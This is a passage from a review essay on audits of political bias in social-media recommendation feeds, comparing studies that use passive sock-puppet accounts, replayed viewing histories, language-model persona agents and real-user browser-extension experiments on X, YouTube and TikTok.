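| Right | Seven centre-right, three right | Donald Trump, JD Vance, House Republicans, Senate Republicans |
| Balanced | Five centre-left and centre-right | Harris and Trump |
| Neutral | None | None |

Between 2 October and 19 November 2024, the researchers collected 9.79 million posts from these accounts' ranked feeds on X. They used the out-of-network posts to study which authors X recommended to accounts that did not follow them.

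The measure of an author's exposure gives more weight to posts near the top of the feed. In a feed of 500 posts, the post at position r has the weight 1.009 × e^(−0.0120r), which is almost 1 for the first post and about 0.3 for the hundredth. The formula gives the top fifth of the feed 70 percent of the attention. Ye and colleagues took that proportion from research on TikTok and YouTube, where the top fifth of an account's videos get more than 70 percent of its views. But that finding describes how views are spread over one creator's videos. There is no particular reason to expect attention to fade at the same rate as a person scrolls down a feed, so the weights are best treated as a guess.

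The neutral accounts produced the most widely noticed result. Among the 20 authors whom X recommended to them most, right-leaning authors had 30.16 percent of the exposure and left-leaning authors 12.92 percent. Most of the rest went to authors with no clear party or media affiliation. The figures were 35.26 and 22.34 percent for the top 50, and 31.39 and 20.83 percent for the top 100. The ratio of right-leaning to left-leaning exposure falls from about 2.3 to about 1.5 as the list gets longer, which suggests that a few very prominent authors account for much of the right's lead.

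Newcomers to X in October 2024 saw more from the right than from the left, which Ye and colleagues call a default right-leaning bias. The figures don't show what an even-handed system would have recommended. If right-leaning authors were posting more on X that autumn, or drawing more likes, a system that favours popular posts would have produced something similar. An account that follows nobody has an empty chronological feed, so there was nothing to compare the recommendations with.

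These accounts were also hard to keep running. Ye and colleagues report that after seven days X switched off the feed of any account that followed nobody, so the team kept creating new ones to maintain a group of 30. Around the election X began to switch such feeds off immediately, and after 5 November only about ten of the older accounts were left. The result therefore mostly describes a user's first week. Even then the accounts were not entirely blank, because X makes every new user choose at least three interests. Ye and colleagues concede that these choices, though random, may have had some effect.

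An author counts as amplified for partisan accounts if the author gets more exposure in their feeds than in those of the balanced accounts. The authors X amplified for left-leaning accounts gained 36.76 percent in exposure on average, and those it amplified for right-leaning accounts gained 30.29 percent. Most amplified authors shared the accounts' political leaning. Left-leaning accounts saw more of Ron Filipkowski, a former prosecutor known for criticising conservatives, and less of Elon Musk and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Right-leaning accounts saw more of the satirical influencer catturd2 and less of the Democratic influencer JoJoFromJerz.

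Ye and colleagues conclude that following a few moderately partisan accounts is enough to fill a new user's recommendations quickly with like-minded voices. Only 14 follows were needed, but they were hardly moderate, since they included a presidential ticket, the party's groups in both houses of Congress and three strongly partisan outlets. The claim about speed is a guess, because the figures are averages over the whole period.

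This result need not conflict with the 2022 study, in which ranking narrowed the gap between left and right, because the two teams compared different things. Duskin and colleagues measured the ranking effect, while Ye and colleagues compared accounts with different friends, which comes closer to the total effect. If the friends' posts were already just as partisan, X could recommend like-minded strangers to a left-wing account without moving its feed further left. Ye and colleagues suggest that X may also have turned towards reinforcing its users' preferences in the meantime. That is possible, but two studies with such different designs can't show whether it happened.

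### The cost of passivity

A passive account can't show how a feed responds to engagement, and the researchers who use such accounts admit this. Bandy and Diakopoulos wrote that they had examined the algorithm "out of the box", although Twitter adjusts it to each user's engagement and web browsing. Ye and colleagues list the lack of interaction among their study's limitations. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit with real users, describes the trade-off in using sock puppets, which give researchers precise control over behaviour but may produce findings that don't hold for people.

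Real engagement could make a feed either more or less partisan, so the passive result is not a lower limit. A person who likes every partisan post may well end up with a more partisan feed than a passive account does, while someone who follows partisans but mostly likes pictures of dogs may end up with a milder one.

For this reason Duskin and colleagues go too far when they say that their results rebut the "filter bubble", the idea that algorithms drive users towards ever more polarised content. The usual explanation for such a bubble is the loop between a user's reactions and the next feed, and their accounts were designed to exclude that loop. They also write that user preference, not the algorithm, mainly determines what people see, but their accounts had no preferences and followed friends whom the software had picked at random or Twitter had suggested. The study does support the narrower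 claim that when a system has data only on whom an account follows, those follows matter much more than the ranking.

Since follows are nearly all that a passive account gives the system, their number matters too. *Auditing the audits* tested this on a simulated platform, using a model trained on volunteers' Twitter behaviour to predict which posts 6,363 French accounts would like or retweet. When accounts followed between 10 and 100 others, the typical post was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. With a realistic spread in the number of accounts followed, the ages were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. An audit using accounts that follow few others would therefore have badly underestimated how much older ranking makes the posts in a feed. Three quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, while Ye and colleagues' partisan accounts followed 14.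 The simulation left out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so its results apply only partly to X's current feed.

The design may also be becoming outdated. X's 2026 system uses a person's recent actions to find out-of-network posts, and a passive account has none. Its recommendations now probably come from whatever method X uses for users with no recent activity. Those recommendations are worth measuring, but people are less likely to get them the longer they use the platform.

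Bartley's team later began having its accounts like posts. On a web page that shares the paper's title, *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter*, Bartley writes that the first study's eight accounts had revealed little beyond differences in the age and popularity of posts. For ten months in 2021 and 2022, the team ran about 30 accounts that all followed the same people, half of them pro-science and half anti-science. The researchers assigned the likes as well as the follows. Some accounts occasionally liked posts at random, some favoured the pro-science side and some the anti-science side. Half of each group read the personalised feed and half the chronological one.

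## The case for accounts that behave like particular people

Bartley's accounts, with their assigned likes, behaved consistently but not much like real people. The objection to such accounts is that a personalised feed responds to choices, so an account whose choices are all alike will show only part of what the system can do. Morosini and colleagues call scripted accounts "flat".

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) used scripted accounts to test the buttons that let YouTube users reject recommendations. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right, and then repeated a single action. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88 percent of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage. Repeating one action makes the result easy to interpret, but people don't normally use YouTube that way.

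The word "persona" used to mean a script. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a TikTok audit whose personas consisted of a location, a language and some interests. The account liked a video if it had a hashtag matching the persona. In newer designs, the account's choices come from the recorded behaviour of a real person or from a language model.

### Replaying a real person's viewing

The most literal way to make an account behave like a particular person is to copy that person's behaviour. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) did this with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans on a panel run by the market research company Nielsen. They took 24,871 sequences of 120 videos from the records of people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. Each video got a partisan score based on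 its channel, with zero for the centre and positive scores for the right.

They picked 125 sequences for the main experiment. In 32 of them the person had watched almost only centrist news, and in the other 93 the person had watched far-right videos, in some cases a great many. Far-right sequences made up only about one percent of the total, so a random sample would have contained too few of them. Each sequence then went through these steps:

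1. Four bots log in to four Google accounts with empty watch histories.
2. All four watch the person's first 60 videos in the original order. They watch each video for half as long as the person did, up to ten minutes. YouTube now has four accounts with the same history.
3. The bots branch. The control bot carries on with the person's next 60 videos. Another bot always plays the video at the top of YouTube's sidebar, a third picks at random from the first 30 sidebar videos, and the fourth picks at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
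4. The researchers compare the partisan scores of the videos that the bots watched after the branch.

They define the person's preference as a difference:

preference = y(control) − y(algorithm)

Here y(control) is the partisan score of the videos the control bot watched, and y(algorithm) is the score for a bot that followed recommendations. A positive value for a right-wing viewer means that the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have recommended unprompted. Because YouTube doesn't give identical accounts identical recommendations, the team planned to run each sequence three times.

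In the regression, the difference was positive for all three ways of following recommendations, at 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for a random homepage video, before allowing for the person's earlier viewing. For comparison, the standard deviation of the partisan scores was 0.08. Each far-right video among the first 60 increased the difference for the top-of-sidebar bot by 0.003, so it would be about 0.06 larger for a person who had watched 20 of them. The four bots hardly differed for centrist viewers. An extra run with far-left histories gave similar results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations moderate what people watch, especially for the heaviest partisans.

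A second experiment measured how long a bot's earlier viewing continues to affect its YouTube recommendations. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist person's history. After about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's, while the homepage still showed a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history of 120 videos slowed the change on the homepage but made no difference in the sidebar. An audit account's past therefore affects its homepage for longer than its sidebar.

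This design combines real tastes with experimental control, which neither drifters nor passive accounts can do. But the difference labelled "preference" also includes some of YouTube's influence, because the control bot follows choices that people in the panel made while YouTube was recommending videos to them. If recommendations had led someone to far-right channels in 2021, the experiment would count the resulting habit as that person's own preference. It can show what would happen if the person stopped choosing and let YouTube decide, but not how they acquired the taste.

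Hosseinmardi and colleagues name other limits, including that they compressed months of viewing into two or three days and had no records from phones. They also think YouTube's 2019 changes to its algorithm may explain why earlier descriptions of the site were more alarming. Replay also needs a detailed log of what real people did, and the bot can't react to anything new. Replay suits YouTube, where people still watch old videos. On X, where the feed is mostly recent posts, a bot that repeated somebody's likes from last year would be liking posts that its feed no longer shows.

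### A language model that recognises what interests the user

An account that has to react to new material needs a way to understand it. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 for this in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They ran 68 accounts through US servers in September 2025 and January 2026. Most had an interest in one of four divisive topics (flat earth, vaccination, climate change or US politics) and a stance for or against. Those accounts also liked cooking videos, which served as the neutral comparison.

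Each account first searched TikTok for its topic and watched 25 matching videos. It waited a day, then spent about an hour a day on TikTok's main recommendation feed, usually for 15 days. For every video, the software sent the title, description, author and a transcript of the sound to GPT-4.1, which classified the video as matching the account's interests or not. The account watched matching videos in full, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two.

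The researchers checked the model against 350 videos they had labelled by hand. It recognised the topic in 95 to 98 percent of cases and the stance in 90 to 100 percent, though they tested stance on only 50 videos per topic. A hashtag rule would probably do worse, since many TikTok videos have little or no description.

When accounts started with both cooking and a divisive topic, about 70 percent of their feed soon matched their interests, but nearly all of the matching videos were about cooking. Other accounts started with a divisive topic only and met cooking videos by chance. Over 15 days, the eight accounts in each topic group saw the following numbers of videos on their topic:

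| Topic | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Pecher and colleagues interpret this as a neutralising effect on topics that attract misinformation. The difference between politics and the other topics is too large to dismiss, and the researchers point out that vaccine hashtags are about as popular as political ones. But the accounts helped cause the effect by liking and bookmarking every cooking video they saw. Someone who worries about vaccines and doesn't care for recipes would not have shown TikTok an interest in cooking that it could cater to instead.

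Accounts with one political stance mostly saw videos that agreed with it. Four other accounts liked videos from both sides equally and saw mostly left-leaning ones. On a scale from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right), their feeds went from about −0.7 to −0.8 in nine days. By contrast, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* had found a Republican skew in the feeds of its bots. The researchers who ran the four accounts suggest that events in the United States in January 2026 may have produced the left-leaning result. Four accounts over nine days are too little evidence to tell whether TikTok or the news had changed.

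Pecher and colleagues present their accounts as more realistic than scripted ones. The accounts are better at recognising videos, but their behaviour afterwards still follows a rigid script. They bookmark everything they like, for example, which few people do. GPT-4.1 both recognised videos for the accounts and labelled them for the analysis. If it misread a certain kind of vaccine video, the accounts would like it for the wrong reason, the analysis would misclassify it, and nothing would reveal the mistake.

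### Fourteen personas on X

Morosini and colleagues let the language model choose the action as well. They drew each persona's age, gender, race, education and city from census figures, adjusting age to match Twitter's users. They took political views from a Pew Research Center survey report that sorts Americans into nine types, from "Faith and Flag Conservatives" to the "Progressive Left". Eight of the 14 personas lean left and six lean right.

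One persona is a white woman between 30 and 49 in New York with a bachelor's degree, whom Pew would call a Committed Conservative. The team prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being this person and gave it Pew's paragraph on what Committed Conservatives believe. They planned 80 accounts for each persona, or 1,120 in all, but only 826 passed X's registration checks.

For each account, GPT-4o first chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts, playing the account's persona. From 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the presidential election, the accounts read both the ranked and the chronological feed every day, in separate sessions.

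For every post, the software sent GPT-4o the persona and the post's author, text, any image and numbers of likes, retweets and replies. The model had to repeat the post, explain its reaction and choose one of four actions: like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The software then carried out that action in a web browser. The accounts never posted anything. The researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it return its most likely answer instead of sampling among several, so accounts with the same persona should react to the same post in nearly the same way.

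Morosini and colleagues see an advantage in fixing the persona beforehand. Anyone who studies real users has to infer their politics from what they like and share, which the feed has already influenced. The prompt sets a persona's politics before X shows it any posts, so the researchers can compare left-leaning and right-leaning users without this circularity.

### The same behaviour with a different birth date

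Suppose a researcher wants to know whether X treats older users differently. Comparing real users of 25 and 55 won't do, because they also like different things. Morosini and colleagues write this ordinary comparison as

E[Y | S = s₁, π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π₀]

Y is the outcome, for instance the share of political posts that an account sees, and E is its average over all the ways the experiment could turn out. S is the signal that X can see, here the stated age. The symbol π stands for the account's policy, the rule that turns a post into an action. In this comparison both the age and the policy change. The quantity they want keeps the policy the same:

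Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

This is the average difference in what X shows accounts that behave by the same rules but send two different signals, such as different ages. It includes knock-on effects. If X shows supposedly older users more politics, and the persona likes some of it and is then shown even more, the whole increase counts as X's response to age.

The New York conservative shows how this worked in practice. The plan gave her 80 accounts, and a random 20 of them kept her original profile. Another 20 gave X a birth date that made her 50 to 64 years old, 20 connected through an internet address in Ohio, and 20 had a man's name. The prompt to GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, so the model went on choosing as a woman in her thirties or forties in New York, whatever X believed. With p for the persona and k for the changed profile, the effect is

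τ_{p,k} = E[Y | C = k, π_p] − E[Y | C = 0, π_p]

where C = 0 is the original profile. Since the researchers assigned the profiles at random, a difference between the groups must come from X's response to the changed signal or from chance.

Averaged over all the personas, the signals made little difference. The team tested three signals against six kinds of content, using the gap between an account's ranked and chronological feeds as the outcome. Two of the 18 effects were significant at the usual threshold. A higher stated age increased toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban state reduced polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Whether an account had a man's or a woman's name had no significant effect on any kind of content. The effects for individual personas went in both directions and were jointly significant,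 but the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

A null result of this kind could mean either that X shows men and women much the same posts or that X didn't detect the change. Accounts state a birth date when they register, but X would have to guess gender from the display name and location from the internet address, and the researchers admit that they can't check whether it does. In one case there was probably no change to detect, because a persona from California got California again as its new location and the accounts' internet addresses matched only the state.

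### What the ranked feed added

The comparison between X's two feeds gave much clearer results. Morosini and colleagues expressed amplification as a percentage relative to the chronological feed. They used a second language model to classify whether posts were political, which side they took and whether they were polarising, meaning setting groups against each other in moral terms. A separate classifier scored toxicity. The table gives amplification for all accounts and for the two political camps. Asterisks mark figures that are statistically compatible with zero.

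| Content | Share of chronological feed | All accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

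The shifts look smaller in absolute terms. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9 percent of the chronological feed and about 18.4 percent of the ranked one, while toxic posts made up 3.9 percent and about 5.4 percent.

Ranking added nearly equal amounts of right-leaning content to the feeds of left-leaning and right-leaning personas. The left-leaning personas did not get more left-leaning content, as they would have if the system simply showed people what they agree with. Morosini and colleagues therefore read the result as a general tilt in X's ranking rather than personalisation. Two years earlier, Duskin and colleagues had also found a small shift to the right in all their groups. The right-leaning personas also lost left-leaning content, so their ranked feeds were more one-sided than their chronological ones.

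The extra toxic content went entirely to the left-leaning personas. The study doesn't explain why. The hostile posts may have come from right-leaning accounts, which would fit with the extra right-leaning content, but the published breakdown doesn't show who wrote them.

The chronological feed was also a skewed baseline. It contained more than twice as much right-leaning as left-leaning content, even though most of the personas leaned left. This may be because the accounts chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, or because the recording covered the three weeks after a Republican victory.

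### How lifelike the personas were

The main reason for using a language model was realism, and here the evidence is weakest. The prompt told the agent to like, follow or read replies at least once every five posts, so that X would have something to learn from. GPT-4o judged each post in a separate request with no memory of earlier ones, so it couldn't have counted to five. It went far beyond the instruction:

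| Action | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Read the replies | 57.1% |
| Ignore | 37.1% |
| Like | 5.8% |
| Follow the author | Less than 0.01% |

The accounts chose an action other than "ignore" on about 63 percent of posts, three times the rate the prompt asked for. They opened the replies to more than half of the posts but followed an author only 13 times in 243,259 decisions, which would be very odd behaviour for a person. They liked about one and a half posts per account per day, which makes them closer to Ye's passive accounts than the description "reasoning agents" suggests. If X's 2024 system learned mainly from likes, replies and shares, as the company says its present one does, the accounts gave it little to learn from.

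Other researchers have instead tried to make their agents less active. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes prompts that remind simulated users how few actions people usually take.

A persona prompt also seems unlikely to produce a particular person. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) collects evidence that simulated survey respondents vary less than real ones. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared the first clicks of real people in usability tests with those of language models that played one persona at a time. The simulated users nearly all clicked on the same thing, with an average of 1.16 different choices per task. A longer description may not help, since Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that richer personas made simulated people more alike. This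 is a concern for a prompt that includes a whole paragraph from Pew.

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Its classifier, trained to guess which of 43 personas had written a post or comment, was right 32.6 percent of the time, against 2.3 percent by chance, so the personas clearly affected the writing. But a recognisable writing voice is different from liking the posts that a real person of that type would like, and Morosini's agents wrote nothing on X.

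*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) argues that researchers must demonstrate human-like engagement rather than assume it. Morosini and colleagues report no comparison between their agents' choices and those of real people, and they admit they don't know how well GPT-4o imitates people on social media. Combining a language model with the idea behind replay might produce a closer likeness. *PsyMemBehav* (2026) criticises most simulations for using generic personas, and instead models real accounts from their recorded behaviour.

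The accounts were also all new. The researchers concede that X may give a profile more or less weight when the account lacks a long history. I would expect more, since a stated age is one of the few pieces of information X has about a new user. If so, the null results for age are more convincing than they would be for older accounts. The amplification results are harder to extend to established users, whose feeds are based on years of likes.

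### Fixed behaviour instead of faithful imitation

Morosini and colleagues answer that their method doesn't need a faithful imitation of people. It needs accounts that all behave by the same rule, and behaviour realistic enough for X to personalise the feed. If GPT-4o is too fond of reading replies, it is equally fond of them whether X believes the account belongs to a woman or a man. Write b for whatever this habit adds to the outcome, and it drops out of the comparison:

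(E₁ + b) − (E₀ + b) = E₁ − E₀

This is a good answer for the tests of age, gender and location, provided the habit adds the same amount on both sides. If X relies on stated age only for users who like few posts, agents that rarely like anything will show an age effect that ordinary users don't experience, and the subtraction won't remove it.

The case is weaker for the amplification results, as the researchers acknowledge. Each account is still compared with itself, but the model's behaviour may have influenced the feedback loop and therefore the size of the effects. The finding that X's ranked feed gave these accounts more right-leaning content is sound, but the 23 percent figure applies to users who behave like GPT-4o.

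The answer also weakens the case for language models. If fixed behaviour is what matters, it would be enough to run copies of a drifter, which acts from a table of probabilities, or of a passive account, each with a different birth date. A language model adds behaviour that depends on the content of the post and differs between a conservative and a progressive. Testing whether that changes the feed would require running passive accounts with the same follows alongside the personas, which the experiment on X did not do.

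Fixed behaviour is also hard to preserve when it depends on a company's product. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for outside software on 14 January 2027 and recommends a newer model, gpt-6-luna, as the replacement. The newer model will behave differently, though it may well play the personas better. After that date, most researchers will be unable to rerun the TikTok audit or the persona experiment with the original action model, while anyone can still run Chen's table of probabilities from 2019 unchanged.

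## The case for studying real users instead

A table of probabilities or a language model can simulate a user, but neither has interests of its own. Some researchers think this makes automated accounts unsuitable for studying how personalisation affects people, which is the question people care about most. A ranked feed depends on its reader's earlier choices, and real readers ignore most of what it shows them. These researchers therefore record the feeds of people using their own accounts, which hold years of follows and likes.

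### The amplification paradox

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) addresses a conflict in research on YouTube. Bots that kept accepting recommendations got increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos, yet people's browsing records showed that they mostly reached extreme channels by other routes, such as subscriptions and links on other websites. The paradox is that the algorithm appears to favour extreme content without driving people to it. The researchers built a small simulation in which both findings hold.

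The simulated platform has 600 users, lined up from left to right, and 600 items: 75 far left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far right. Each user has a fixed utility for every item, a number for how much that user values it. Far-left and far-right items have a high utility for only a few people at either end of the line. To score an item for a user, the recommender finds the ten users with the most similar histories and checks how many of them consumed it:

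score = Σ (similarity of neighbour × 1 if the neighbour consumed the item, otherwise 0) / Σ (similarity of neighbour)

An item scores 0.3 if three of a user's ten neighbours consumed it and all ten are equally similar to the user. In each round the recommender offers 20 new items and the user picks one. All users first choose by taste for about 60 rounds, which builds up their histories. The researchers then replace one user's history with a single item and let that user continue in one of two ways.

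In the first simulation, users picked items at random, as a bot might. They were offered more and more far-left and far-right items, wherever they started. For those who began with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 percent in the first round to about 17 percent in the twentieth. In the second simulation, users were more likely to pick items they valued more. Those who started in the centre rarely saw or picked extreme items. No group consumed more extreme content than it would have chosen from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

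A bot that accepts anything can expose a real tendency in a system, even if real users seldom trigger it. The tendency is related to small audiences, not politics, and the researchers expect to see it with harmless niche subjects such as Japanese carpentry too.

The simulation shows that the two findings are compatible. Its makers claim no more than that, comparing it to an "existence proof". They ran it with one set of parameters. Users' tastes never change in it, so it leaves out what people who worry about recommendation algorithms fear, that users will come to like far-right videos by being shown them. The result also depends on how amplification is defined. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call a topic amplified only if users consume more of it than they would if they chose freely from the whole catalogue. By that standard, a feed that shows a committed extremist only extremist videos may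 not amplify anything.

Evidence from YouTube fits their explanation, since the replayed histories of heavy partisans were more partisan than YouTube's own suggestions. The argument is weaker for Twitter because it concerns accounts that accept recommendations, and a passive account accepts none. Duskin and colleagues respond that they set out to measure how the system treats a given set of friends, and they make no claim about amplification once a user starts to react. The criticism does apply to any audit that infers what people consume from what was shown to an account with no preferences of its own.

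### Twitter's own experiment

Twitter was able to run the cleanest possible test on real users. When it introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it left out a random 1 percent of its users, who kept the chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4 percent of the other users. Several of the researchers worked for Twitter. They measured reach, the number of people who had a tweet at least half visible on their screen for half a second:

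amplification = (share of the ranked group reached / share of the chronological group reached − 1) × 100%

An amplification of 100 percent means that ranking doubled the audience. The team calculated amplification for tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking increased the audience of the largest mainstream right-wing party more than that of its left-wing counterpart. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Liberals gained 43 percent and the Conservatives 167 percent. In Britain, Labour gained 112 percent and the Conservatives 176 percent. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

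When the researchers compared individual politicians instead of parties, the link with the right disappeared. Both results can be true, because politicians share audiences. For example, two members of one party might each reach the same 10 people in the chronological feed, and ranking might double each politician's audience to 20. The party's reach doubles if those are the same 20 people and quadruples if they are 40 different people, although each politician gains 100 percent either way. The right's advantage may therefore arise because ranking shows its politicians to audiences that overlap less, which a comparison of individual accounts would miss.

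For news outlets, the result depended on which service rated them. With AllSides' ratings, which Chen's and Ye's groups also used, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and right-wing outlets gained slightly more than left-wing ones. With Ad Fontes' ratings, partisan left-wing outlets gained little compared with the others.

Even this experiment was not perfectly controlled. People in the chronological group saw posts that people in the ranked group had shared, so ranking affected them indirectly. Huszár and colleagues think this made their figures too low. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment changed during the experiment.

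The figures also average over all users in a country, which can hide differences between groups. *Auditing the audits* simulated a French platform and found that ranking by predicted likes and retweets increased the appearances of far-right legislators' tweets by 69.6 percent across all users. Among far-left users alone, it increased Communist legislators' tweets by 42.2 percent and cut those of the centrist governing party by 30.8 percent. Most groups got more tweets from their own side, though far-left users also got more from some far-right legislators, apparently because both were hostile to elites. The simulation did not copy Twitter's system, so it doesn't refute the real experiment, but it does show that an average tilt to the right can hide a tendency to show users more of their own side.

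### What volunteers' browsers recorded

Researchers without Twitter's cooperation can ask people to install a browser extension that records the posts on their screens. For *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) recruited French volunteers through newspapers, radio and advertisements on Twitter, and offered each a report on the political diversity of their feed. The 463 people they analysed followed 682 accounts on average, about fifty times as many as Ye's partisan audit accounts did.

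They asked whether a group of friends got more room in the ranked feed than its output would suggest:

a(G) = (shown(G) / (published(G) × a_F) − 1) × 100%

Here a_F is the fraction of all friends' posts that the person was shown. If a_F is 10 percent, and a group of friends published 200 posts and the person was shown 30 of them, then a(G) is 30 / 20 − 1, or +50 percent.

| Volunteers' politics | Number | Like-minded friends | Other notable change |
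|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 51 | +21.8% | Right-leaning friends −11.2% (compatible with zero) |
| Left and centre-left | 92 | +21.1% | Right-leaning friends −31.4% |
| Centre-right | 33 | −23.8% | Friends further to the right +88.0% |

The feed showed people on the left more posts from their own side, while it showed people on the centre-right fewer from theirs and more from further right. Far-right posts were 4.2 times as common among recommended posts from strangers as among friends' posts for far-left volunteers, and 1.9 times as common for centrists. The centre-right result rests on 33 people and is very uncertain, with a range from 31 to 168 percent for friends further right. Too few far-right users volunteered to produce a result. About 2.2 percent of friends' posts were toxic, and ranking raised that share by almost half.

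Researchers who study real users can record what people see and also ask whether they wanted to see it. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues had 806 American users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of their ranked feed, while Twitter's API supplied the first ten of their chronological feed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The extension covered the page while it collected them. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

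The ranked tweets were more partisan than those in the chronological feed (by 0.24 standard deviations of the chronological tweets), angrier (0.47) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24). After reading them, people thought worse of those opponents. Participants liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall (0.06), but they liked the political ones less (−0.18).

An audit account could not have produced that last result, because it has no preferences. The result also weakens the idea that ranking just gives people what they want. Stated preferences have problems too, though. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, the resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the ranked one. But the drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other side and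 fewer attacks on the reader's own side.

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* went further and changed people's feeds. In late 2023, 243 participants ran an extension for three weeks. In the first week it only recorded. In the second it locked X's home page to either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, and in the third it switched each person to the other feed, so everyone served as their own control. The ranked feed showed less news than the chronological one, from sources that were less like-minded, less extreme and marginally more reliable. The researchers had predicted the opposite on all three qualities. People's behaviour changed with their feeds, but their opinions of the platform hardly changed.

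### Ranking and the follow list

All these comparisons treat the list of followed accounts as the user's own choice. An experiment with X users published in *Nature* in 2026 gives reason to doubt that.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American X users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023 and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 76 percent had been using the ranked feed before the study and 24 percent the chronological one. The team could therefore test both switching ranking on for people who had it off and switching it off for people who had it on.

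Switching on the ranked feed moved political opinions to the right. Of the 1,206 people who had been on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalty and feelings about the other party did not change. Switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect.

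To find out why, the researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants who had agreed to share their account names. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those moved to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. The increase was largest for accounts of conservative activists. Follows of liberal accounts did not change significantly. People whose ranking was switched off kept following the same kinds of accounts.

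Posts from the newly followed accounts then appeared in the chronological feed. After seven weeks of ranking, the share of posts by conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60 percent. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching ranking off in an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram didn't change people's politics. Ranking had already influenced whom people followed, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off.

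The evidence on follows is weaker than the headline result suggests. The comparison among people who could be switched to the algorithmic feed uses only 556 follow lists, so the gap between 11.7 and 8.0 percent is about ten people. The team collected the lists only once, at the end, and relies on random assignment to have made the groups similar at the start. A check of the chronological feeds from before the experiment supports this assumption. The contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is less secure, because people had chosen their original feed. Those who had chosen the chronological one were older, whiter and better educated, and may have differed in unmeasured ways. Still, the follow lists and the feeds support the same conclusion, and it would be surprising if people never followed anyone they had discovered in their feed.

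A researcher who copies a real person's follow list into an audit account treats the list as a cause of what the feed shows, but earlier ranking may have shaped part of that list. The total effect can't be cleanly divided between friends and ranking, because the chronological feeds also reflect past ranking. The audit accounts that other researchers ran on Twitter and X could hardly have detected ranking's influence on follow lists, because Ye's accounts had fixed lists, Chen's drifters never saw the ranked feed, and Morosini's personas almost never followed an author they came across.

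### Agreement and disagreement with audit accounts

Most audits of Twitter have asked whether its ranked feed favours one political side, and studies of real users and of audit accounts have reached much the same answer. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* used Milli's data on real users, matching the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. It found that right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feed, whichever party the reader supported. Elon Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 people and the ranked feeds of 179.

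| Source | Whose feeds | Date | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Twitter users in seven countries | 2020 | Mainstream right gained more than mainstream left in six countries |
| Duskin and colleagues | 18 audit accounts | November 2022 | Authors about 0.1 further right on a scale from −1 to +1 |
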